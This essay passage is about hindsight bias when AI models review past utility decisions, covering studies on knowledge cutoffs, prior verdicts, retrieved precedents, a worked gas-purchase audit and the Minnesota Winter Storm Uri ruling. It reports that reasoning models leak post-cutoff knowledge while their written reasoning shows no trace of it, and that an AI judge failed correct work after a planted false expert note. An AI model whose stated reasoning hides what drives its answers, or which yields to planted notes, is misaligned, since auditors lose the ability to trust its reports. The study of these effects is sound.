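The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model's knowledge cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on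 the first group than on the second.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have learned. The instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap, ranging from 33 percent on politics questions to 91 percent on business questions. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, an AI reviewer could set aside the outcome of an obscure dispute over gaskets more easily than the cancellation of a well-known nuclear plant.

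Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally difficult, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, so the gap probably did not arise because the later questions were harder. Comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024 gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff fell before those events, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after them, scored 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could have learned, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

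Models trained to reason at length before answering had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.086 against 0.064. Yet in 98.8 percent of cases, their written reasoning didn't refer to anything after the permitted date. In one example, a Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. The quoted reasoning cites earlier wars and gives a starting point of 10 to 20 percent, but the model's answer was 4 percent, and no ceasefire came. A good forecaster might have gone that low without knowing the result, so an auditor can detect the leak only from scores over many questions, not from a single answer.

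Newer models have replaced all nine, so 48 percent is not a reliable figure for a reviewer in late 2026. But a test that includes newer models suggests that the problem has not gone away. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models monthly snapshots of American economic data, each limited to what statisticians had published by that month, and asked them to predict the direction of the market. Every snapshot came in four versions:

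- with its date and other details of the period
- with the date alone
- with the date and identifying details removed
- with a false date, five and a half years away from the true one

Jia then compared how often a model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and in 36 calm ones. For example, suppose a model that sees the date predicts a fall in 60 percent of its predictions for crisis months and 30 percent of those for calm months, a gap of 30 points. If the gap shrinks to 10 points when the date is hidden and the economic data stay the same, the date alone added 20 points.

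The date added between 14 and 33 points in all six models from 2026. It had a clear effect in four of five models from 2025 and in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. The cause may be newer training methods or more recent training text, and the experiment can't separate them. When Jia falsely labelled ordinary data with the date of a crisis, the models became pessimistic, so they were responding to what they had learned about the period and not to the figures they were given.

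Some of that knowledge was available at the time. A manager in October 2008 also knew that banks were failing, even if a table of economic statistics did not show it. Jia therefore describes the effect as knowledge of the period, not necessarily recall of what the market did next. The model mixes the two, which makes a prudence review difficult. An AI reviewer may draw on the bank failures, which the manager knew about, or on the recovery of 2009, which had not yet happened, and a reader can't tell from the verdict alone which of them influenced it.

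### When the outcome is in the file

A model may find it easier to set aside an outcome stated in the prompt, because the instruction can point to that exact fact. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. One situation might describe a runner who skips breakfast, with feeling faint as one result. In one set of calls, the models estimated how likely each result was. In another, Jhang told them that a result had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone.

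People who know what happened later usually shift their judgments towards that outcome. When Jhang told four recent configurations of three models to ignore the outcome, their judgments shifted slightly away from it. The table shows the average change in percentage points, and the last column gives two of Jhang's figures for what happened without that instruction.

| Configuration | Told to set the outcome aside | Not told to |
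|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 |

The result is encouraging for auditors who can't avoid disclosing an outcome, because one sentence was enough to stop these models from shifting their answers towards it. Without that sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol's figure jumped by 46 points. This may not be hindsight bias in the ordinary sense, because the model may have taken the question to be whether the event had happened, which it had. But an auditor who words a question carelessly would get the inflated figure whatever the reason.

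Moving away from the outcome is also an error, though a smaller one. In the Duluth drawbridge case, the city should have hired an operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. If a fair estimate was 12 percent and an AI reviewer overcorrected by three points, it would estimate 9 percent and excuse the city. Whether shifts of this size occur with rare events is unknown. They also depend on the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the shift in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort changed from −4.0 to +0.5.

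The experiment used short, ordinary situations, whereas an audit's prudence file can run to thousands of pages that mention the outcome repeatedly. The items are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Jhang treats the reverse shifts as descriptive because the planned test was for the human pattern. Most importantly, the models estimated probabilities and did not judge anyone's conduct, so the experiment did not test for outcome bias.

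### Earlier verdicts and similar cases

A file may also contain somebody else's opinion of the decision, such as a staff memo that calls it imprudent. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight models to grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes adding a low score that an earlier judge had supposedly given. They had picked that score at random, regardless of the text's quality. Seven of the models gave lower grades when they saw it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test on a company's own data, a wrong earlier label overturned about 10 percent of correct judgments. Neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on the grades.

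Those models are now old, but a newer reviewer may have the same problem even if it can check the facts for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect a database after another agent had moved 200 rows into it. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but after reading a false note from a supposed expert, it failed the agent with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. That is a single example, but it closely resembles an auditor's AI that verifies every entry in a purchase log and then defers to the memo.

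A commission might also show an AI reviewer past rulings in similar cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such records on 65 requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like that were close calls under written rules. They placed three nearly identical past cases beside each request and changed only whether the record said "approve" or "deny". In one request, a guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the record showed three denials, and in all six when it showed three approvals.

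Across all the requests, switching the records of past decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points, and ordering it not to rely on them reduced it only to 29.1. Four of the seven models tested followed the records. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

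These records contain decisions in other cases and don't reveal how the decision under review turned out. Following precedent is often right because similar cases should be treated alike, but it can also spread errors. If hindsight made a commission too harsh in its earlier rulings, an AI reviewer could reproduce that harshness in a new case without knowing how the new case ended. The risk is greatest where cases closely resemble each other, as disconnections do. When Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with past cases modelled on a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

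Past cases can still influence a model's verdict after their recorded decisions are deleted. With no decisions shown, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the neighbouring cases had strong claims than when they had weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor complaint next to a flat with no water at all. An auditor who wants an independent verdict should therefore have the model judge each decision by the written standard before it sees any comparison.

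### What each remedy fixes and what it costs

Auditors have four remedies that do more than ask a model to forget. They work against different sources of hindsight.

| Remedy | Outcome in the file | Outcome learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff | No effect | Removes it |
| Using a model trained only on text up to a date | No effect | Removes it |
| Removing identifying details | Little effect | Makes the case harder to recognise |
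| Withholding the outcome | Removes it | No effect |

The comparison of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is good evidence for choosing a reviewer with an earlier cutoff. The cutoff has to fall before the outcome became known, but it can come after the decision. If an auditor reviews a purchase within a few months, even a very recent model may qualify, because developers need time to train and release a model after collecting its data. For older decisions, the auditor has to use an older model, if its developer still offers one. No capable language model has a cutoff early enough for the June 2010 decision to continue building the Turk coal plant.

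Auditors also need to test the model's cutoff. Jia compared measured cutoffs with the developers' stated dates for seven models and found that five were earlier than stated, by up to eight months, and one was a month later. That last model could have been trained on an outcome that its stated date appeared to rule out. The measurements concern financial markets, so a utility commission would need to repeat them with events in its own field. Jia's full test cost between $19 and $30 for a mid-priced model, which is very little compared with the cost of a disputed power plant. The auditor must also switch off web search, which some recent models use by default, or the reviewer may look up the outcome.

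For decisions from long ago, researchers have trained models only on text from before a chosen date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose training text, including its instruction-following examples, ends in 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a separate model for each yearly cutoff, each trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To check that the training data contained no later text, the researchers measured how well a model predicted text from different years. Its predictions got steadily worse for text written after the cutoff, as expected if it had not seen that text.

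Training a model only on text from before a given date makes it much less capable. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* acknowledges that this restriction necessarily lowers performance. The largest models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on a trillion tokens. They come close to LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, in common sense and reading comprehension. Such a model might usefully estimate how likely a fall in gas prices seemed in 2010, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether 600 pages of engineering reports justified finishing a plant.

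Removing names, places and dates lets an auditor keep using the strongest reviewer, but the strongest reviewers may also be the best at working out what is missing. When Jia hid the date of economic data from before the models' cutoffs, GPT-5.5 identified the correct year every time, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 9 percent of months. Jia concludes that masking "removes the trigger, not the knowledge". Hindsight can also survive in the wording of a file that someone wrote afterwards, such as a summary that mentions "the first warning signs" and so reveals that trouble followed.

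Masking has another drawback in a prudence review, because the standard is whether a decision was reasonable under the circumstances. A reviewer who can't tell that it is April 2020 can't understand why the owners of the Ohio coal plants changed how they ran them. If the auditor hides the year, the reviewer also won't know which forecasting tools existed. Masking suits routine decisions, such as whether a clerk read a certificate correctly, much better than decisions that depended on the state of the world.

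Withholding the outcome is easy, and it is the only one of the four methods that deals properly with an accident report in the file. But removing the last page isn't enough, because the rest of the file can also hint at the outcome. A complete file on a failed pump, for example, contains the tests that turned out to matter, which engineers ordered because of what earlier tests had shown. An auditor therefore has to cut the file off at the moment of decision, which is possible only if the company kept reliably dated documents.

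The reviewer may still guess that something went wrong if auditors send it only failures. Mixing in decisions that ended well, without labeling the outcomes, removes that clue.

Withholding the outcome also discards any evidence it holds about the decision. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of AI systems' clinical decisions, addresses a similar problem with two separate assessments. One judges each decision as of the time the system made it. The other uses later evidence to establish whether the system invented a fact or used one from after the decision, but it does not score the quality of the care. An auditor of power purchases could likewise let a second reviewer use the outcome to test the truth of the records, while the first decides whether the purchase was reasonable.

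Whether an auditor should accept a less capable model because it has no information about the outcomes depends on which mistakes the auditor can correct. Take the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, of which 100 were careless and 45 were careful but ended badly. Suppose the newest model flags 90 of the careless decisions but, because of hindsight, also flags 15 of the 45 careful ones. An older model with no information about the outcomes flags none of the 45, but only 60 of the careless decisions. The older model spares 15 managers an unfair finding but misses 30 more careless decisions. If the model's verdict is final, that may be a fair exchange. If a person reviews every flagged decision, the newest model is the better choice, because the reviewer can clear the 15 careful decisions but would never see the 30 additional careless ones that the older model misses.

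## A review procedure worked through on one case

Reviewers can judge a decision without knowing its outcome only if someone else has already chosen the decision, established when it was made and assembled the file. A commission therefore needs a sequence of steps as well as a standard. Most of that sequence can come from the 1980s investigation of Michigan's Enrico Fermi-2 nuclear plant, which examined the need for the plant, then its cost, then individual decisions.

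### How Michigan's staff investigated Fermi-2

Burns and colleagues describe a team of seven investigators from the commission's staff. A separate committee of twelve set the scope and guidelines and settled questions that affected the whole case, such as how to adjust for inflation and how to count work that crews had to redo. The investigators sent more than 440 requests for information and interviewed senior managers, contractors, suppliers and foremen.

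To choose which decisions to examine, the staff looked for long delays, design faults that had forced major changes, and weak control of labour, quality or suppliers. They also looked at anything for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cited the company. They did not blame managers for unforeseen events, but managers could not treat every new safety rule as a surprise. The rules were changing so often that a careful company would have expected more changes.

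Comparing costs before examining decisions saved effort, but a careless company whose costs were low by luck would have escaped scrutiny. This order also meant that the people judging the managers already knew the plant was expensive. Burns and colleagues conceded that outcomes may influence even the investigations that best fit their guidelines. They also asked how much any expert's opinion of a decision depends on knowing its result.

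### An order of work for AI decisions

A commission can keep Michigan's practice of narrowing the inquiry in stages while giving the screening and the judging to different people:

1. Choose the triggers for a review before anything goes wrong. Kansas law in the 1980s, for example, made a utility prove its costs were prudent if a plant's overruns exceeded 200 percent of the original estimate. For an AI agent, the triggers should also include error totals and a random sample of decisions.
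2. Name the decision and the moment when someone, or some system, made it.
3. Freeze the information set. A person who will not judge the decision collects what was known or knowable at that moment and removes everything later.
4. List the options that were open, with their costs and risks as they looked at the time. NASUCA tells consumer advocates to treat an analysis of alternatives "constructed post-hoc" as a warning sign.
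5. Have the reviewers write down a verdict and their reasons before they learn the outcome.
6. Reveal the outcome and, if the decision was imprudent, measure the loss it caused.

AI makes some of this work easier, because investigators can rerun the same version of an agent on the frozen file, which they could not do with Fermi-2's managers. Volume is the harder problem, because an agent may make thousands of small decisions and a full inquiry is expensive. One stage of a dispute over Michigan's Midland nuclear project took 300 days of hearings and produced about 39,000 pages, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Association of Businesses Advocating Tariff Equity v. Public Service Com'n*. For most AI decisions, reviewers will have to judge the agent's standing instructions and a sample of what it did under them.

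In the Prairie Island case, Minnesota's commission decided whether Xcel was at fault before it decided how much Xcel owed. It found in late 2024 that Xcel had lacked proper safeguards and had not supervised the workers who cut the cables. Working out the refund took another 17 months, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *More than $40 million to be refunded to Xcel customers* (2026). Xcel argued for credits that would have cut the refund by more than $26 million, while its large industrial customers showed that it had underestimated the loss. The commissioners did not judge Xcel's conduct blind, because they already knew about the outage. The Attorney General's Office, which opposed Xcel, also says the company did not admit that its workers had cut the cables until a state analyst found a discrepancy in its compliance paperwork. Routine checks can therefore be a useful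 trigger for review even when everyone already knows about the failure.

### Why blame and improvement need separate reviews

A prudence investigation assigns responsibility without using hindsight, while a management audit uses hindsight to find improvements. Suppose one team tries to do both after an AI agent makes a costly purchase. The team finds that a second weather feed would have led the agent to a better choice, and recommends buying one. The recommendation is sensible, but in a report that also assigns blame, it looks like a finding that the company should already have had the second feed. The company's lawyers then have a reason to dispute the recommendation, and its engineers have a reason to tell the investigators as little as possible. The team could also err by stopping once it finds that everyone acted reasonably, which would leave the agent with only one feed.

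Accident investigators face a similar problem. *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) notes that safety experts have often criticised hindsight because it makes accidents look simpler than they were, so people learn less from the reports than they could. People tend to settle on a single cause and blame whoever was closest to the result.

Motavalli and Nestel describe a training exercise in which a medical student and a nursing student treat a simulated patient who feels sick and dizzy. The patient's blood pressure drops, recovers briefly and then collapses, and the heart stops. Afterwards the medical student says they should have called for help much earlier, the instructor agrees, and several others resolve to do so in future. But there were only two of them, and sending one away would have halved the team treating a patient who might still have recovered.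 The lesson doesn't address the hard part, which is recognising when getting help is worth being one person short.

This example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Motavalli and Nestel found no earlier article devoted to hindsight bias in this kind of training. The example does suggest that a management audit can also go wrong, because auditors are free to use the outcome but can still mistake one bad result for a general rule. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing an exercise to discuss it before the outcome is clear.

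### An agent that buys gas

Suppose a gas utility has an AI agent secure 1 million units of gas for a week in mid-February. At 9:00 on 1 February, the agent can buy ahead at $4 a unit or wait and pay the market price, which will be $30 in a cold snap and $3 otherwise. The supplier offers contracts for 400,000 or 800,000 units, and company policy requires the agent to take one of them. The agent takes the smaller contract, and a cold snap follows.

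| Bought ahead | Total cost in a cold snap | Total cost otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $19.6 million | $3.4 million |
| 80% | $9.2 million | $3.8 million |

The company had told its commission to expect a bill of about $3.7 million. The actual bill is more than five times that, which justifies a review. A clerk assembles a file containing only information available by 9:00 on 1 February, including the two contract offers, the weather forecasts, past prices and the agent's instructions. The reviewers receive it among files on other weeks' purchases, so they can't tell that this one ended badly.

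If p is the chance of a cold snap, the average price of waiting is:

30p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 27p

Waiting costs more than $4 a unit on average when p is above 1/27, or about 3.7 percent. Each extra unit bought ahead lowers the expected cost when p is above that point and raises it when p is below. With a 2 percent forecast, waiting costs $3.54 a unit on average, so the agent's choice has an expected cost of 400,000 × $4 + 600,000 × $3.54, or about $3.72 million.

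| Forecast chance of a cold snap | Average price of waiting | Expected cost, 40% ahead | Expected cost, 80% ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.54 | $3.72 million | $3.91 million |
| 10% | $5.70 | $5.02 million | $4.34 million |

The agent's choice was sound if the forecast was 2 percent but not if it was 10 percent. The reviewers' verdict therefore depends on which forecast the company knew or could have known. Someone who had seen the $19.6 million bill would find it easy to believe the higher figure was obvious.

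The company may have had both forecasts, from two services. If the services had been equally accurate, a careful manager might have averaged the forecasts to 6 percent, which still favours the larger contract. Near the 3.7 percent threshold, either contract can be a reasonable choice. At 4 percent, for example, the larger one is only $32,000 cheaper on average. Even at 2 percent, a manager could reasonably pay an extra $184,000 on average for the larger contract, because it would keep the bill in a cold snap to $9.2 million. At 10 percent, the smaller contract has little to recommend it, because it costs $680,000 more on average and carries the greater risk.

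### Measuring what the imprudence cost

If the reviewers find the choice imprudent, the commission compares what the company paid with what it would have paid under the reasonable option:

$19.6 million − $9.2 million = $10.4 million

The commission disallows only $10.4 million of the bill because customers would have paid $9.2 million even if the agent had chosen well. It also has to subtract any extra cost of the better choice. If storing another 400,000 units would have cost $100,000, the disallowance falls to $10.3 million.

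The commission can properly use the outcome to calculate the disallowance because it has already decided whether the choice was reasonable and now needs to know how much the choice cost customers. The $680,000 difference in expected cost helped show that the choice was unreasonable, but it isn't the amount customers lost. If the weather had stayed mild, the choice would still have been imprudent, but it would have saved customers $400,000 and the commission would have had nothing to disallow.

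The amount disallowed also depends on which alternative the commission uses. Suppose the supplier had also offered a contract for 600,000 units, and a reasonable manager could have chosen it because demand was uncertain. The bill would then have been $14.4 million, $5.2 million less than the company paid. In that case, the commission should disallow $5.2 million unless the evidence shows that the company would have bought more.

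A management audit of the same purchase has a different aim, and its auditors might add a second forecast or have the agent ask for approval when forecasts disagree. They should be wary of concluding from one bad week that the agent must always take the larger contract. If the true chance of a cold snap is 2 percent, 50 such purchases will include one cold snap on average. The smaller contract would then cost $186.2 million over all 50 and the larger one $195.4 million, so always taking the larger one would cost customers an extra $9.2 million.

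### Three changes to the facts

Suppose the public forecast rose from 2 to 10 percent on 29 January, but the agent's data feed had stopped updating the day before. The agent's choice fitted the data it had. But the company could have known the newer figure, because it was on a public website and a daily check would have taken almost no effort. The review should therefore judge the company's choice to let the agent spend millions of dollars without checking the age of its data. The conclusion might be different if the feed had failed five minutes before the purchase and the forecast had changed after that.

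The commission must also establish whether the stale feed caused the loss. Investigators can run the same version of the agent 100 times with the 10 percent forecast. If it takes the larger contract in 95 runs, an up-to-date feed would probably have prevented the loss. If it takes the smaller one in 95 runs, repairing the feed would not have helped. In that case, investigators should ask why the company gave purchasing power to an agent that responded so poorly to a warning, and whether reasonable testing would have revealed the problem.

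Suppose the feed worked and an employee approved the purchase after ten seconds. With a 10 percent forecast, the choice is still imprudent and the loss is still $10.4 million, but the approval affects which level of the company is at fault. Ten seconds is long enough to read a screen that shows $5.02 million beside $4.34 million, and an employee who approved the more expensive option would need a good reason. If the screen showed only the quantity and the price, the employee had nothing to check, and whoever designed the approval is at fault. With a 2 percent forecast, the hasty approval would have caused no loss to disallow, because a careful employee could also have approved the purchase, but a management audit should still report it.

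If the log is missing, the commission may still be able to judge the purchase from other records. Invoices show how much gas the company bought in advance, and the weather service's archive shows the public forecast at 9:00. If that forecast was 10 percent, the commission can find the purchase imprudent, and if it was 2 percent, the company has good evidence for its defence. The log matters more if the company says it relied on a private forecast of 1 percent when the public one was 10 percent. The forecaster may be able to supply a dated copy. Otherwise the commission has only a claim the company made after it had seen the bill, and the company should lose if it carries the burden of persuasion.

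### Minnesota's ruling on the 2021 winter storm

Minnesota regulators decided a case of this kind after Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. The storm froze gas equipment in Texas and other producing states just as demand for heating rose, and wholesale prices soared. Four Minnesota utilities ran up about $660 million in extra costs. In August 2022, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2022) barred them from passing on $58.5 million of those costs to customers. The table combines the commission's figures with the costs given in the Star Tribune's *Minnesota consumers will pay $600M in extra costs from February 2021 storm* (2022).

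| Utility | Extra cost | Disallowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint Energy | $409 million | $35.7 million | 8.7% |
| Xcel Energy | $179 million | $19 million | 10.6% |
| Minnesota Energy Resources | $65 million | $3 million, by settlement | 4.6% |
| Great Plains Natural Gas | $8.8 million | $845,000 | 9.6% |

In the invented case, the cold snap adds $16.2 million to the bill and the commission disallows 64 percent of that. Minnesota's commissioners disallowed about 9 percent, even though the utilities had also relied heavily on the market. CenterPoint bought 42 percent of its supply on the market during the storm and Xcel bought 54 percent, according to the Star Tribune's *State says Xcel's inoperable gas plants added tens of millions*. The commissioners disallowed only what the companies could have saved by particular steps, such as drawing more gas from storage.

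The parties disagreed about what the utilities could have known. In May 2021, the state's Commerce Department said it had found no evidence that the utilities knew about the coming prices when they bought. Utilities usually buy between 7 and 9 in the morning for the next day, and the department understood that on Friday 12 February they had to buy for a whole holiday weekend without knowing the final price.

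The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, which represents consumers, answered with forecasts and private messages in its *Comments of the Office of the Attorney General*. On 5 February, the federal weather agency put the chance of hazardous cold in the central United States, including Texas and Oklahoma, at 60 percent or more for the week of the storm. On Thursday 11 February, an Xcel trader called the day's prices "ridiculous" and expected worse on Friday. At 7:15 on Friday morning, a supplier told Great Plains to expect next-day gas at about $50 a unit.

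These messages are good evidence of what the traders knew on the day they sent them, but the utilities' options were changing just as fast. On 5 February, Great Plains staff discussed a fixed-price offer of $4.50. A week later, the company turned down one at $85. A reviewer who combined what the traders knew on Friday with the previous week's price would be judging a choice nobody had. The 5 February forecast is fairer evidence for judging the $4.50 offer, though it predicted cold weather and not a particular price.

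The case about storage was stronger because it did not depend on predicting the peak. The utilities had cheaper gas in storage, and the coldest part of a normal winter had passed. The Commerce Department argued that holding the gas back would have been costly even if the market price had reached only $20. Similarly, a reviewer of the invented purchase needs to show only that the chance of a cold snap was well above 3.7 percent, not exactly what it was. The department calculated the loss as $90.2 million, the difference between the utilities' actual costs and what they would have paid if they had used all their available storage. The commissioners allowed much less for this, including about $12 million for CenterPoint.

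Nearly half of the $58.5 million concerned peaking plants, which hold reserve gas for emergencies. The commissioners disallowed $14.7 million of Xcel's costs and $12.4 million of CenterPoint's because the companies had not used the plants enough. Both companies said the plants were for shortages, not high prices. The Commerce Department at first agreed and said that using them to limit prices would need further study. If reasonable managers shared that view in February 2021, the commissioners came close to applying a standard that emerged only after the storm. But a manager who could see gas selling at many times its usual price could have considered using a reserve without a new policy.

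An earlier failure also limited Xcel's choices during the storm. Its largest peaking plant had malfunctioned and leaked gas six weeks before, and the company had then closed two smaller ones as a precaution. Commissioner Matt Schuerger said the plants should have been available and that Xcel should then have used them. He was criticizing two decisions, and a review should date and judge each separately, because the managers who left the plants out of service in January did not yet have February's forecasts.

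Other reviewers judged the evidence differently. Two administrative law judges had found all $660 million prudent, and Commissioner Valerie Means agreed with them in each of the 4–1 votes. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office had asked for a disallowance of $379.8 million. It argued in part that three of the utilities could have saved about $84 million by arranging to buy more gas through a trading hub where prices stayed far lower. All four companies accepted that buying from several places was good practice. But the $84 million is the saving from the hub that turned out to be cheap, and a manager arranging pipeline capacity in advance could not have known which hub that would be.

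The commissioners left most improvements for later. They told the utilities to propose ways of protecting customers from future price spikes, according to News From The States' *Utilities may not charge Minnesotans for entire cost of 2021 winter storm*. They also intended to consider better planning methods that autumn, according to KVRR's *$60 Million in Utility Spending Tied To Feb. 2021 Storm Rejected*. A company could therefore accept a new rule for using peaking plants without admitting that it should have followed such a rule in 2021.

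Xcel, CenterPoint and Great Plains asked the commissioners to reconsider, but the commissioners refused in December 2022. The Star Tribune's *State regulators reject appeal by Xcel, CenterPoint* (2022) reports that Xcel had questioned the calculation of its disallowance, citing its demand forecasts and gas reserve margins. Any such calculation should account for reserves, because a utility that emptied its storage at the start of a cold spell might have run short before the end. The commission should therefore compare the utility's costs with those of a manager who kept a sensible reserve, not one who knew when the cold would end.

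## Who pays when a reasonable decision causes harm

Even if everyone acted reasonably and no one is to blame, someone still has to bear the loss. Customers pay the costs that a utility commission finds prudent, and an injured person receives nothing if a court finds that the company was not negligent. If the electric company had tested its agent on handwritten certificates, given the clerks time to read them and watched the error totals, the agent might still have cut off a dialysis patient's power. A reviewer could find every decision reasonable, and the patient would still have a hospital bill. People who had no say in a decision often bear the loss unless another rule shifts it to someone else.

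### When customers do not pay for prudent spending

Utility law has such a rule in the used-and-useful test, under which customers pay only for assets that serve them. Burns and colleagues found only a few recent cases in which a commission relied on prudence alone. Most commissions also cited another test, often this one. A half-built power station fails it, as does a finished one that nobody needs. The idle plant built on an 80 percent forecast would therefore fail, even though building it was a good decision.

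The two tests can favour opposite sides. A nuclear plant that runs well but cost twice its budget is used and useful, so a prudence review is the greater risk to the utility. A cancelled plant serves no customers, so the utility's best argument is that it was prudent both to start the project and to cancel it.

In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), two Pennsylvania utilities, Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power, argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the Constitution entitled them to recover prudent spending from customers. They had joined a venture in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. After the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island, the partners cancelled four of them in 1980. Duquesne had spent about $34.7 million on the four, and Pennsylvania Power about $9.6 million. A state investigation found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, and the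 state utility commission let them recover the money over ten years. But in December 1982 the legislature barred utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public". Pennsylvania's highest court held that the law covered the cancelled plants.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the Constitution protects a utility against rates that are unjust overall, not against unfavourable treatment of a single cost. Duquesne's loss was about 1.9 percent of its rate base, and the company could still earn 16.14 percent on shareholders' equity.

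The ruling is limited because the loss was small. Rehnquist warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods, so that investors paid for bad investments but did not profit from good ones. Justice Scalia, joined by two others, added that courts might have to count all prudent investment when judging whether a utility's total return was too low. By then Pennsylvania had reversed its policy, and since 1985 its commission has again been able to let utilities recover prudent spending on cancelled units.

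The warning about switching matters because investors can charge for a risk only if they know about it. Suppose investors in the $800 million plant know there is a 20 percent chance that nobody will need it and they will lose everything. To break even on average, they must get back $1 billion if the plant is needed, since 0.8 × $1 billion is $800 million. Customers then pay nothing if the plant isn't needed and $200 million more than it cost if it is. If the legislature adopts the rule after the company has built the plant, investors bear the loss without having had a chance at the extra payment.

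Pennsylvania's commission had originally split the loss by letting Duquesne recover $3.5 million a year for ten years, with no return on the unpaid balance. Discounted at the company's allowed overall return of 11.64 percent, those payments were worth about $20 million at the start, so customers would have borne about 57 percent of the $35 million loss and shareholders the rest. A commission could split the loss the same way when a utility prudently buys an AI system and later has to switch it off.

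Vermont stretched the test much further. Lesser, an economist at a consulting firm, recounts in *The Used and Useful Test* that nine utilities there signed a 30-year contract in 1987 for power from Hydro-Québec. The state's Public Service Board approved it, and forecasts of rising fuel prices made it look like a bargain. Then a recession cut demand and natural gas became cheaper. Customers were using the power, but the board refused to let the utilities recover its full cost because the contract was not *economically* used and useful. Lesser objected that a test based on later market prices confuses good decisions with good outcomes and requires managers to be clairvoyant. The objection is decisive if the board meant to judge the managers. A state could defend the test as a way of sharing risk, but then it should announce the rule beforehand and let investors gain when a contract turns out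 to be cheap.

### The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability for AI mainly care about companies' incentives. A developer that releases a risky system earns the profits while other people bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. The standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax. Nobody can measure a model's risk the way they can measure a ton of carbon dioxide, but people will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system and company.

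Negligence law gives companies a reason to be careful, but little reason to cut back on activities that remain risky even with care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) therefore compares the two rules by their effect on both how much care people take and how much of an activity they do.

Suppose an AI agent switches parts of the electricity network on and off. Even with every worthwhile precaution, each switching operation has a 0.05 percent chance of ruining $10,000 worth of someone's equipment, an expected harm of $5.

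| Reason for switching | Gain to the company | Worth doing under negligence? | Worth doing under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring power after a fault | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding a high market price | $8 | Yes | Yes |
| Making a very small saving | $2 | Yes | No |

A careful company pays nothing under negligence, so it switches for all three reasons. If it makes 100,000 switches a year for the smallest savings, it gains $200,000 and other people lose $500,000. A court could find those switches themselves negligent, but courts seldom ask whether someone should have done less of an activity. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer article, American law does not treat simply refraining from building or deploying an AI system as a reasonable precaution.

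The argument weakens if the people at risk can more easily change what they do. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Precaution and Activity Levels* (2014) notes that negligence is then usually the better rule, because it leaves them a reason to avoid the danger. Customers of a monopoly utility, however, can do little to avoid its agent.

American courts apply strict liability to some activities that are dangerous even when people take care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts usually also require that the activity be uncommon. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but many use AI, so the rule would fit developers better than deployers. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon. A dangerous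 activity does more total harm when it is common, so the argument about how much of an activity people do applies at least as strongly.

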